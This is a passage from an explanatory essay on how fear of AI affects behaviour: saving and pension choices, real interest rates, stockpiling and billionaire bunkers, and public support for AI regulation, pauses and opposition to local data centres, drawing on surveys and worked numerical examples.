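If she is sure there will be a future (*s* = 1), she saves about 10.6. Her average later income has fallen to 88, and she would save 6 even if she were certain of getting 88. The other 4.6 is precautionary saving in the strict sense, because it comes from uncertainty about her income.

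| Chance that there is a future | Saving if her job is safe | Saving with a 20% risk to her job |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10.6 |
| 80% | −11.1 | 1.5 |
| 70% | −17.6 | −3.6 |

The negative numbers mean that Leila borrows. A 23% chance of extinction fully offsets the effect of the risk to her job, so a pollster who found her saving nothing extra might wrongly conclude that AI didn't worry her.

This is an illustration with invented numbers. It leaves out children, interest and banks' reluctance to lend to people who may lose their jobs. A 20% or 30% chance of extinction within one's lifetime is also more than most people expect. The median American in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey gave 15%, and that was for the whole period up to 2100.

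Hope can increase spending, as fear of extinction can. If Leila were certain that AI would double her later income to 200, she would borrow 50 now. So people who spend more because of AI aren't necessarily afraid of it.

### American workers who expect to save less

Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, looked for precautionary saving among American workers but found that more of them expected to save less. They used the same Boston Fed survey in which the share of workers afraid of losing their job to AI had doubled in a year, to just over 10%. In December 2024, 11% of workers expected to save a lower share of their earnings the following year than they had that year. By December 2025, this had risen to 21%.

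Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect a lower saving rate. That estimate controls for many other differences between workers, including whether their saving rate had recently fallen, so it doesn't just reflect finances that were already getting worse.

A shortage of money seems to explain much of the result. In the 2025 survey, 41% of workers said they could not have afforded the same goods and services they bought in 2024. Of those workers, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. With other differences held constant, trouble affording things raised the chance of expecting to save less by 13 percentage points among workers who weren't worried about AI. For workers who both had trouble affording things and worried about AI, the increase was nearly twice as large.

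In the published estimates for 2025, worried workers were about 5 points more likely than unworried ones to expect a lower saving rate. Among workers who could afford less than before, the gap was around 12 points. These workers were 41% of the total, so they could account for the entire 5 points (0.41 × 12 ≈ 5). If so, worried workers who could afford at least as much as before were about as likely as unworried ones to expect a lower rate. The figures come from separate calculations, so this is far from certain, but it suggests that worry about AI lowers expected saving mainly among people with little to spare.

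A worker doesn't need a scarcity mindset to save less. If groceries now take up the money she used to put aside, she will save less however clearly she thinks about the future.

The survey question can also miss precautionary saving. A worker who expects to lose her job next year might save hard this year and plan to live on the money afterwards. She would correctly answer that she expects to save a lower share next year, and her answer would count as evidence against precautionary saving. Chapleau and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that precautionary saving makes sense only for workers who don't expect to lose their job soon.

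The survey also treated saving as separate from investing, so someone who moved her monthly savings from a bank account into shares could report saving less. The survey recorded what people expected to do, not what they did.

The survey also included few worried workers. Each wave covered about 1,300 heads of household, some of whom had no job, so the two waves together can't have included many more than 200 workers who feared losing their job to AI. Chapleau and colleagues found the strongest effects among worried men and worried workers over 45, but they warn that several of their groups were small. The gap between worried and unworried workers also fell from about 15 points in 2024 to about 5 in 2025.

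### Pension contributions in Luxembourg

In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi asked workers in Luxembourg about the risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their jobs or tasks. Those who saw more risk saved more through voluntary pension plans. The extra saving came mainly from the kinds of workers who tend to have less stable jobs.

Comparing the savings of more and less worried workers couldn't show that perceived risk caused the saving, because people who are cautious about everything would both worry more about AI and pay more into a pension, even if neither affected the other. Lee and colleagues try to get around this with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that change how much risk people see but don't otherwise affect their saving.

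As an invented example, take two similar towns, one of which has a newspaper that runs a long series about AI and jobs. Suppose that people in that town put their risk of losing their job 10 points higher, on average, and pay €50 a year more into their pensions. Then:

effect of each extra point of perceived risk = €50 / 10 = €5 a year

Cautious people live in both towns, so their caution doesn't distort the comparison. But if the newspaper also told its readers to start a pension, some of the €50 would come from the advice, and the €5 estimate would be too high. Statistical tests can't fully rule out this problem, so the conclusion that perceived risk causes saving depends on how good the instrument is.

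The American and Luxembourg results may conflict less than they seem to. The Americans reported what they expected to do, while the Luxembourg study measured pension contributions. A worker who stopped adding to her bank account and paid the money into a pension instead could count as saving less in the American study and more in the Luxembourg one.

Spare income could also matter. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in Europe, and its workers may have more left at the end of the month than Americans who have just had a year of high prices. But the effect came mainly from people in less stable work, who probably have less to spare than their colleagues, and this counts against the explanation. Still, some insecure jobs pay well. A software contractor, for example, can earn a high salary without knowing where she will be working next year.

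People in the two countries also have different things to worry about. A pension is little help to someone who loses her job next year, because savers usually can't withdraw the money until they are old. It makes more sense for someone who expects AI to interrupt her career and leave her with less to retire on. The Luxembourg workers may therefore have been preparing for a poorer old age, whereas the Americans were thinking about the next 12 months.

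The most likely reading of both studies is that workers who feel threatened save more if they can afford to. Researchers could test this by asking the same workers about AI every few months and tracking their bank and pension accounts.

### A forecast that made Japanese workers keener on AI

A randomised experiment would be better evidence than either study. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) ran one and reported it in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The researchers told some full-time workers that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others that the figure was 47%. Their main analysis covers 2,399 workers in the United States and 1,726 in Japan, who took part in May and June 2024.

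The researchers didn't ask participants whether they would save or spend more, so the experiment can't settle the question. It does show that people's beliefs about AI and jobs are hard to change. About 70% of the Japanese and 55% of the Americans gave exactly the same estimate for the coming year before and after reading the forecast. In both countries, people who had read a forecast of 47% expected AI to replace only about three percentage points more jobs within ten years than people who had read a forecast of 14%.

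Even so, the higher forecast made Japanese workers more willing to use AI at work. About 75% of those who read it wanted to, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. The effect looks larger when Aoki and colleagues express it per percentage point of jobs that people expect AI to replace. They estimate that each extra point raises willingness to use AI by 4.9 points for expectations about the next year, 2.2 points for the next five years and 1.4 points for the next ten.

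These are three versions of one result. Aoki and colleagues used the same method as the Luxembourg study, with the random choice of forecast as the instrument. By their estimates, reading a forecast of 47% instead of 14% raised expectations by about 1 point for one year ahead, 2.3 points for five years and 3.6 points for ten. Dividing the five-point difference in willingness by each of these gives roughly 5, 2.2 and 1.4. But the forecast changed all three expectations at once, so it is misleading to credit the whole effect to any one of them, and the five-point difference is safer to use.

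In the United States, the higher forecast had no clear effect on willingness to use AI, perhaps because many more Americans were already using it. The forecast may have made Americans expect less demand for their own jobs in the coming year, but that estimate could easily be due to chance.

Workers can also take precautions by learning to use AI, which doesn't require spare cash, or by retraining. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% of whom feared losing their job to technology. The workers who felt most at risk were more willing to retrain, though the survey doesn't show how many of them signed up for a course. Even so, a study that looks only at savings could miss the main thing that worried workers do, especially those with low incomes, who were more worried than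 others.

Researchers also don't know whether people react differently to a risk because AI is the cause. *AI versus Human Sources of Earnings Risk and Perceived Economic Well-Being* (You, 2026) describes a planned experiment with 645 American workers. Each imagines a 50% chance that some of their tasks will go either to an AI system or to another person, which would cut their earnings by 40%. If those who imagine AI feel worse about their finances, the source of the risk matters as well as its size. However, the plan doesn't include a measure of saving.

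### People who have stopped saving for retirement

A few people who work on AI say they have changed their own finances because of it. Wong (2025) reported in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares doesn't pay into a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, because he doesn't expect the world to last long enough for him to use it. Soares fits the model well because his *s* is close to zero.

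Other cases look similar but have different explanations. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* reported in 2023 that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't contributing to his 401(k) either. He thought the long-run risk of a catastrophe was substantial and wanted money he could get at quickly. That is a reason to keep savings elsewhere, and he could have been saving as much as ever. The Luxembourg workers did the reverse, responding to the threat by putting more money out of reach.

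Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon stopped saving for their children's college education. The children were eight and six, and the couple expected AI to be smarter than most people by the time they grew up. They spent some of the money on an expensive holiday. Sharon Korinek said that she had been careful with money all her life and that most people looked at them "like we're crazy".

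Thinking that a degree would no longer be worth its price would have been enough for the Korineks to make that choice, even if they didn't fear extinction. A family with a college fund and no interest in AI might make the same decision if tuition doubled. Marketplace also interviewed Joshua Clymer, who had taken a gap year from Columbia University and didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would probably replace most jobs within two decades and wanted to work on AI safety while he still could.

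A worker would need an extreme belief to give up on retirement saving altogether. Suppose he earns 100 now and will have a state pension of 20 when he retires. In the two-period model, he saves 40 if he is sure of living to spend it, 35 if he thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will end the world first, and 20 if he thinks the chance is 50%. He stops completely only when it reaches 80%. He keeps saving until then because he would be very poor in old age if the world survived, and that possibility matters a lot even when he thinks it is unlikely. The model therefore already accounts for some people's argument that anyone who faces disaster should simply plan for the case in which they survive.

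Fear of extinction is unlikely to have much effect on ordinary people's pension saving. Many Americans put the risk at around 15%, but over a period that ends long after most of them expect to retire. The fear would have to be much stronger, or the date much closer, to have a visible effect on national saving figures.

People save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) review several studies of this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and lengthened people's lives, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer. In the United States, people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease,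 which lowers life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These are good reasons to think the model describes something real, but a diagnosis or a new medicine is definite and personal, unlike a guess about AI made in answer to a pollster. The closest historical comparison is fear of nuclear war. In a study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, saving rates tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more likely, but the sample was small and the countries differed in many other ways.

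### What would happen to interest rates

If enough people stopped saving, interest rates would rise. If everyone were like Leila with a 70% chance of a future, they would all want to borrow and nobody would want to lend, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest. At a rate of about 10%, Leila would want neither to borrow nor to save.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to work out what financial markets expect from AI. They look at *real* interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. Their simplest version is a standard formula:

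*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

The real interest rate is *r*, the growth rate of consumption is *g*, and σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. The term ρ covers both ordinary impatience and the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, so the real interest rate is 2% if consumption grows by 1% a year. If AI raised that growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%, because people who expected to be rich soon would see little point in saving.

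If people expect either extinction or a huge increase in wealth, interest rates should therefore rise well before it happens. Carvalho, Ferrero and Nechio (2016) argue in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates* that rising life expectancy has the opposite effect, lowering real rates because people save more for a longer retirement.

At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain, far below 31%. In a 2023 online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in the next 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong. Halperin later said that real rates still didn't look particularly high.

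Low real interest rates are a much better argument against explosive growth than against a moderate risk of extinction. The median American's estimate of a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2023, comes to about 0.2% a year. If every investor in the world shared that estimate, real interest rates would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher, a difference too small to notice. Even Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would add only a little over one percentage point.

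The evidence linking real interest rates to expected growth is decent, but it covers only ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues used forecasts from up to 89 countries and found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates. No country in the data expected anything like 30% growth, so applying the finding to transformative AI is a big step.

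Growth might also not reduce people's desire to save. If AI led to a treatment for ageing, for example, a person might want to have as much money as possible when it arrived. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods of this kind could keep rates low even if markets expected rapid growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues also accept that growth wouldn't raise rates if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours'. Fear of extinction could still raise rates in all these cases.

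Fear of losing a job makes the prediction less clear. Suppose investors expect AI to make the average person much richer but think they might end up with nothing. They would want to save in case that happened, which would push interest rates down. So low rates could mean that people expect little from AI, or that they expect a great deal but worry about their share.

In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over human labour, and the households that are richest when it arrives control most of the AI workers. People therefore have a strong reason to build up wealth beforehand, even if it earns them little in the meantime. In the main version, interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth. If Maresca is right, high interest rates would not show that people had given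 up on saving.

A modest rise in real interest rates would also be hard to interpret because heavy government borrowing and companies' borrowing to build data centres push rates up. Rates mostly reflect the views of people and institutions with a lot of money to lend, so workers who can't save have almost no influence on them, however much they worry about AI.

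## Whether people stockpile or build shelters because of AI

People who expect AI to cause empty shops and power cuts have a reason to store food and water instead of saving for a pension they may be unable to spend. Researchers know a fair amount about what makes people stockpile, mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic, but the evidence on whether people stockpile or build shelters because of AI consists of interviews, second-hand remarks and the claims of companies that sell bunkers.

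### Why people hoarded toilet paper

*Influence of perceived threat of Covid-19 and HEXACO personality traits* (Garbe, Rau and Toppe, 2020) reports a survey of 996 people in 22 countries, conducted after shoppers in Europe and North America began stockpiling toilet paper. People who felt more threatened by the virus stockpiled more. Those high in Emotionality, a personality trait that includes a tendency to worry, felt more threatened and so tended to stockpile more. Conscientious people also tended to stockpile more, which suggests that some people were planning ahead rather than panicking.

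The findings on personality conflict, though. According to *Understanding COVID-19-Related Behaviors, Worries, and Attitudes among Chinese*, a study of Danes and Britons found that conscientious people stockpiled less. The link between perceived threat and stockpiling has been more consistent. *Predictors of stockpiling behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany* also found it, and linked stockpiling to what people thought others were doing and to the benefits and obstacles they saw in it.

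These are associations, and people who have stockpiled toilet paper may describe the virus as more threatening to justify it. *A systematic review and realist synthesis on toilet paper hoarding* found eight published studies from the pandemic, of which four were purely theoretical and only one analysed what people actually bought.

A shop can sell out even if few customers are afraid, because people may buy more when they see others buying. For example, a shop might receive 110 packs of toilet paper a week for 100 households that normally buy one each. If 20 frightened households buy two, customers want 120 packs and ten households go without. The next week, every household has good reason to come early and buy two, whether or not it fears the virus. If they all try to, they will want 200 packs.

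Most of the conditions that drive hoarding are missing in the case of AI. Someone who fears AI doesn't know which goods will run out, or when, and doesn't see her neighbours carrying home supplies because of it. She also loses little by waiting until next month to buy. So even if perceived threat did cause hoarding in the pandemic, the large share of Americans who see a threat from AI won't necessarily start stockpiling.

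### The rush for supplies in November 2026

Conditions closer to those of the pandemic arose in November 2026. WAMC's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) describes a week in which Outlook users lost their email, Apple Pay failed and a ground stop halted flights across the United States. The Pentagon had recently announced that it was preparing major bases to run without outside support, and European governments had told people to gather food and medicine. These warnings gave people a specific danger to prepare for and a list of supplies to buy.

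There were signs of a rush to buy supplies. An author who writes about preparedness said that a radio he had mentioned in a video sold out on Amazon in two days and that the price of military ready meals had doubled. Krystal Christensen, who makes videos for more than 400,000 followers, filmed a Costco in Utah that had only a few boxes of generators left. She posted the video about a week before the outages, so the outages can't have caused the shortage, though the official warnings might have. Both also have audiences that grow when people are nervous, and Costco didn't answer questions about its sales.

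AI is one worry among several. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) also links the boom in prepping to outages and threats to infrastructure. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026) lists an AI takeover alongside nuclear war and financial collapse and leaves readers to choose among them.

The case of Teri Brown, a 47-year-old from the Denver suburbs, shows how hard it is to separate AI from other reasons for stockpiling. She told WAMC that she was really worried about the electrical grid, and that AI and political unrest also concerned her. She and her husband have stored extra food and bought two 55-gallon water tanks, which would last them 55 days at the common rule of thumb of a gallon per person per day. These supplies are a sensible precaution against a long power cut, but they wouldn't protect the couple from an AI that tried to kill everyone.

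Brown would presumably say yes if a pollster asked whether AI was one of her reasons for preparing, but she would probably name the grid as her main reason. No pollster seems to have asked the public either question. The answers would need to be compared with a base rate, because many households keep supplies for storms and power cuts, as governments advise. A better survey would ask people what they had bought since a particular date and whether they would have bought it if they weren't worried about AI.

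The timing weakly suggests that warnings about AI were not enough to make people rush to stockpile. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September received more than 174 million views. A rush would have been likely then if such warnings were enough, but the reports of one came in November and concerned the grid and the internet. However, Brown began stocking up before the outages, so the September warnings may have influenced some people without causing shortages.

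### The claim that half of tech billionaires have bunkers

Journalists have been writing about rich preppers since well before ChatGPT. Many repeat a guess by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who told The New Yorker in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017), a summary published that January by India's domain-b, gave an underground bunker as its example.

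Hoffman meant something much broader than a bunker. Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026) explains that the insurance could also be a discreet property in another country, and that Hoffman compared the decision to buying a holiday home. If most billionaires own a house abroad, he could be right even if hardly any of them have a bunker.

Buyers' reasons for choosing such houses are also hard to check. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* quotes Hoffman as saying that "buying a house in New Zealand" was a coded phrase, "wink, wink, say no more". The same article mentions a luxury estate agent who told CNN that none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world. That doesn't settle their motives, because clients who are preparing wouldn't say so openly if Hoffman is right, and some may just like New Zealand.

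### What is known about particular people

Mark Zuckerberg has the best-documented shelter. Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, describes an underground space of roughly 5,000 square feet on his estate in Hawaii. Zuckerberg calls it a "little shelter" and denies that it is a doomsday bunker. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary of an article in Der Spiegel, mentions a reported blast-proof door, which is more than a storm cellar would need. But the door isn't evidence that he built the shelter because of AI, and in September he was among the executives who rejected a slowdown.

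Other examples are weaker. Smith (2024) writes that Bill Gates is "rumored" to have underground areas beneath all his homes. Omni includes a city for 400,000 people that it says the investor Marc Andreessen is building in California, but a city that size is unlikely to be a private refuge. Peter Thiel tried to build a partly buried property in New Zealand, and Exame reports that the local authorities refused permission in 2022 because of the landscape. But he had become a citizen there in 2011, twelve years before the public statement on extinction from AI.

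Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he prepared for survival, and listed guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns* reports that he worried about nuclear war and synthetic pandemics as well as hostile AI. Some of the items suggest those other disasters, since potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine and antibiotics treat infections. Dupré, however, presents the stockpile as preparation for an "AI-inflicted armageddon". The NDTV article also says there is no credible public evidence that Altman owns the underground bunker shown in *Artificial*, a film about him and OpenAI.

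Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally as capable as people). The remark comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) quote a researcher from the book who was present and who said that Sutskever belonged to a group that expected AGI to bring about "literally a rapture". Sutskever has since left OpenAI, and his remark expressed a plan to build a bunker but doesn't show that anyone built one.

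### Why bunker sellers' figures are weak evidence

Ron Hubbard, who runs Atlas Survival Shelters, attributes demand for his bunkers to war and politics. He calls the company the "Amazon of bunkers", according to The Independent. In March 2026 he reportedly said that inquiries had risen tenfold since the start of the war with Iran. A later social media post quotes him as saying that sales jumped after midterm elections because conservatives "feel like we lost our country". Both quotations appear in *Оцеляването на най-богатите*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

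A 2024 Fortune article on bunker sales is about nuclear war, and it quotes the claim that such a war is "very survivable" for anyone not killed in the initial blast. A government radiation specialist agreed that people can avoid fallout, but he advised going into the sturdiest building nearby, which needn't be a bunker.

Bunker makers have reported surges in demand of up to 1,000%, according to Exame, but a rise from one inquiry a week to eleven would be enough to produce that figure. Inquiries are also free, while the cheapest model from the Czech company Oppidum costs €7.5 million, so many inquiries may not lead to sales. Sellers also benefit from reporting high demand, since the pandemic studies suggest that people are more likely to buy when they believe everyone else is buying. Audited sales would be better evidence, but they still wouldn't show what the buyers feared. One consultancy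 valued the world market for underground bunkers at $3.07 billion in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so most of that demand can't be due to chatbots.

### AI researchers who plan shelters

A few people name AI as their reason for preparing. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* summarises a report by Rob Price for Business Insider about an AI researcher whom Price calls Henry. Henry thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that AI will become advanced enough to threaten humanity within a few years. He wants to build a shelter with high-quality air filters and three years' worth of food, to protect himself from germs that someone might create with AI's help.

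Price also interviewed Ulrik Horn, whose company Fønix sells such shelters for $39,000 and planned its first deliveries for 2026. Horn is particularly worried about *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might not recognise. He thinks AI will be able to create them in five to ten years. A third interviewee, James Norris, has built a "survival sanctuary" in Southeast Asia and helps others do the same as part of his business. The researcher has no such business, and has made a plan but not built a refuge.

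Some Anthropic employees have been looking at remote properties for private refuges, according to The Korea Daily. The headline refers to "tech workers" buying bunkers, but the article describes people looking for land and mentions no purchases. It also recalls 2023 court filings which revealed that foundations linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had discussed buying the Pacific island of Nauru to build shelters there. They never bought the island. The shelters were meant for a catastrophe short of extinction, one that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. At the upper end, about 800,000 people would still be alive.

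David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University whom Price interviewed, thinks that intelligent, like-minded people in Silicon Valley live and work together, read the same forums and find it hard to give up an extreme view of AI. If Thorstad is right, AI researchers may see their peers preparing for disaster, much as pandemic shoppers saw other people filling their trolleys. Most Americans don't know anybody who is planning a shelter because of AI, but Henry might know several. That could make building one seem normal to him, though his fear of engineered germs could still be justified.

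### When preparing is worth the cost

Someone who thinks AI might end the world has surprisingly little reason to buy tinned food. If AI kills everybody, the food is useless, and if life goes on as normal, it was unnecessary. It helps only in between, for example if someone uses AI to shut down the power grid or start a pandemic. The value of preparing is then:

value = *p* × *h* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster in which the supplies would help, *h* is the harm they would prevent, and *c* is their cost. Nadia, a hypothetical buyer, spends £300 on food, water and batteries. She thinks there is a 5% chance of such a disaster over ten years, and she would pay £10,000 to avoid the hardship the supplies would prevent. They are therefore worth 5% of £10,000, or £500, to her, which is £200 more than they cost.

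The chance of extinction can lower *p*, although it isn't itself in the formula. If Nadia came to believe that AI had a 50% chance of killing everybody before any lesser disaster happened, her 5% would fall to 2.5%, and the supplies would be worth £250, less than they cost. The same reasoning leads a few people in AI to stop saving for retirement. It also means that the most pessimistic people shouldn't necessarily be the keenest preppers.

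Storms and ordinary power cuts also count towards *p*, and nobody can predict how an AI disaster would affect a particular household. Both points favour buying cheap things that are useful in many emergencies. Spending a few hundred pounds and a few days on preparation may well be reasonable. Beyond that, someone who can help make AI safer would probably do more good, even for herself, by spending the time on that instead.

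Henry's shelter is a harder case. If he counts his own death as a loss of $10 million, a $39,000 shelter is worth buying if it has at least a 0.39% chance of saving his life. But it can save him only if he gets inside before he is infected, the filters work, and the world outside is habitable when his food runs out. If mirror bacteria had spread permanently through the soil, three years of food would only postpone the problem. If the threat were an AI trying to eliminate people, the filters would offer little protection.

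### Why the rich prepare

The calculation is different for a billionaire. A $10 million house is 0.2% of a $5 billion fortune, the equivalent of $400 for a household worth $200,000, and the billionaire can also use it for holidays. Some billionaires think in these terms. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Evan Osnos, who wrote the New Yorker article, described a call after the 2016 election in which a friend at a hedge fund told the entrepreneur Justin Kan that if Donald Trump turned out to be a dictator, the "expected value" of an escape hatch would be very high.

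This explanation fits the early dates and the variety of disasters that rich people mention. It also means that their purchases are very weak evidence of how likely they think a disaster is, since a hedge this cheap makes sense even if the chance of disaster is a fraction of one per cent. A worker who stopped contributing to her pension because of AI would be giving up far more, relative to what she has.

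But a cheap hedge doesn't explain why some people stockpile guns and ammunition, which are useful against other people but not against a virus or a superintelligent machine. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, told Osnos that he had food, motorcycles, guns and ammunition, and that he had had eye surgery so he wouldn't depend on contact lenses. Antonio García Martínez, who used to work at Facebook, bought five acres on an island and brought in thousands of rounds of ammunition.

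AI contributed to that fear indirectly. Osnos found that people in Silicon Valley expected driverless lorries and similar technology to put Americans out of work, and worried that the unemployed would turn on those responsible. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal who dislikes the survivalist trend, said people feared "the pitchforks". In 2017, some of the people behind AI seem to have been less afraid of the technology than of what angry workers might do about it. They bought what they thought they would need in case of unrest, and they bothered because the cost was low.

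Status probably plays a smaller part. Some of the bunkers Exame describes have swimming pools and art galleries, which aren't necessary for survival. But a secret refuge is a poor way to impress strangers, and Osnos was told that he would find little about the subject in public. A refuge might still impress friends who know about it, though having eye surgery as a preparation wouldn't.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes being invited to a private meeting in the desert, where very rich people asked him about cryptocurrency and then whether Alaska or New Zealand was the better place for a bunker. According to Vesti.bg, he accuses such people of leaving poverty and worse behind them and wanting to escape before it reaches them. Osnos's interviews partly support him, because some people preparing for unrest expected their own industry to cause it. Rushkoff's meeting is weaker evidence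 about the rich in general, since those who attended may have been unusually interested in escaping.

Owning a refuge also doesn't show that someone has given up on everybody else. Altman had his supplies in 2016, yet he called for slower AI development in 2026. Levchin suggests a better test, which is to ask people who talk about the apocalypse how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. Researchers could similarly compare how much rich people with and without refuges spend on preventing disasters. If those with refuges spent less, or ran their AI companies more recklessly, Rushkoff's charge would be much stronger.

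He also has a practical objection. People need each other to survive a disaster, he says, and neighbours who have nothing to eat will come to the bunker for food. An owner could hire guards but would have to trust them.

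## Whether fear of AI turns into opposition

A shelter protects only its owner, and most people who fear AI couldn't afford a good one. They can oppose AI instead, though some forms of opposition demand much more of them than others. Telling a pollster that AI needs more regulation takes a few seconds. So does supporting a pause, although a pause might make them wait longer for better software or medicines. People who keep a data centre (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services) out of their town may lose jobs and tax revenue. Voting because of AI means giving up a say on other issues, joining a protest takes an evening, and refusing to use chatbots means going without a useful tool.

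Far more Americans oppose a data centre in their area than would prefer a ban on more powerful AI to safety standards, so opposition doesn't simply shrink as it requires more sacrifice.

### Support for regulation

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, while 8% preferred no regulation.

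The poll's wording probably raised support for standards. One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) said the standards would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons, while "no regulation" would leave users responsible for any illegal activity. In another, 84% of voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, but voters who thought the risk was small and still wanted Congress to act had no good answer to choose.

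The institute may have inflated support for regulation, but a pollster with no such stake also found a large, though smaller, majority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Another 26% chose "about the right amount", an option the institute hadn't offered voters.

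Even among the few people who told Annenberg that AI's effect on the country would be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little, so support for regulation needn't come from fear.

### Support for a pause or a ban

When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between standards and a ban on building more powerful AI, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the same ban. Because support depended on the alternative offered, a journalist could accurately report that either most voters or about one in five favoured a ban.

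The ban was also milder than a permanent one, because it would end once research had shown that more powerful systems were safe. In September, 48% of Americans told Politico that they wanted to suspend development, a share that falls between the institute's two figures.

At least 44% of the institute's voters must have preferred standards to both of the alternatives (78 + 66 − 100). The ban could have been the first choice of at most 21%, and no regulation of at most 8%. Standards were therefore the most popular of the three, and many who chose the ban over no regulation probably preferred standards to either. The laboratory staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for less than a pause.

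The institute's figures for young voters deserve less trust. In its opt-in sample, the share more concerned than excited about AI was 41% among voters under 35 and 73% among those 65 and over. In Pew's random panel, however, young adults were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Restricting the sample to likely voters might explain some of the difference, but so might careless answers.

### Opposition to local data centres

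In Annenberg's first survey of 2026, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. By June and July, 61% opposed it and 14% supported it, according to the centre's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%.

This was a real change of opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes 1,241 people who answered both times, and opposition among them rose by 12.5 points. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, a difference that could easily be chance.

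Other pollsters report different levels of opposition, partly because they treat undecided people differently. Gallup found in March that about seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). Nearly everyone in that poll took a side, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents that month were neither for nor against. Unlike Annenberg's question, Gallup's also mentioned AI.

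Many opponents would accept a data centre under some conditions. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) describes a July survey of 2,202 registered voters about a project that would disclose its electricity use, pay for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Of these voters, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. But they didn't have to consider whether a company would keep those promises, which residents often argue about.

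### What a higher electricity bill does to support

Data centres are the most visible way that AI competes with people for scarce resources. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Politico poll in which 37% of Americans would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Draeger also reports that electricity costs worried people more than job losses, by 29% to 21%.

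Both results look less dramatic in the original account, *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). The pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,093 adults in January. Among people who had been likely to support a project, support fell to 39% at $25 a month. If those people were 37% of the sample, 39% of them is about 14% of all adults, so the 12% at $50 is probably also a share of all adults, including those who had never supported the data centre. In that case, about a third of the original supporters (12/37) would still want it at an extra $50 a month, or $600 a year.

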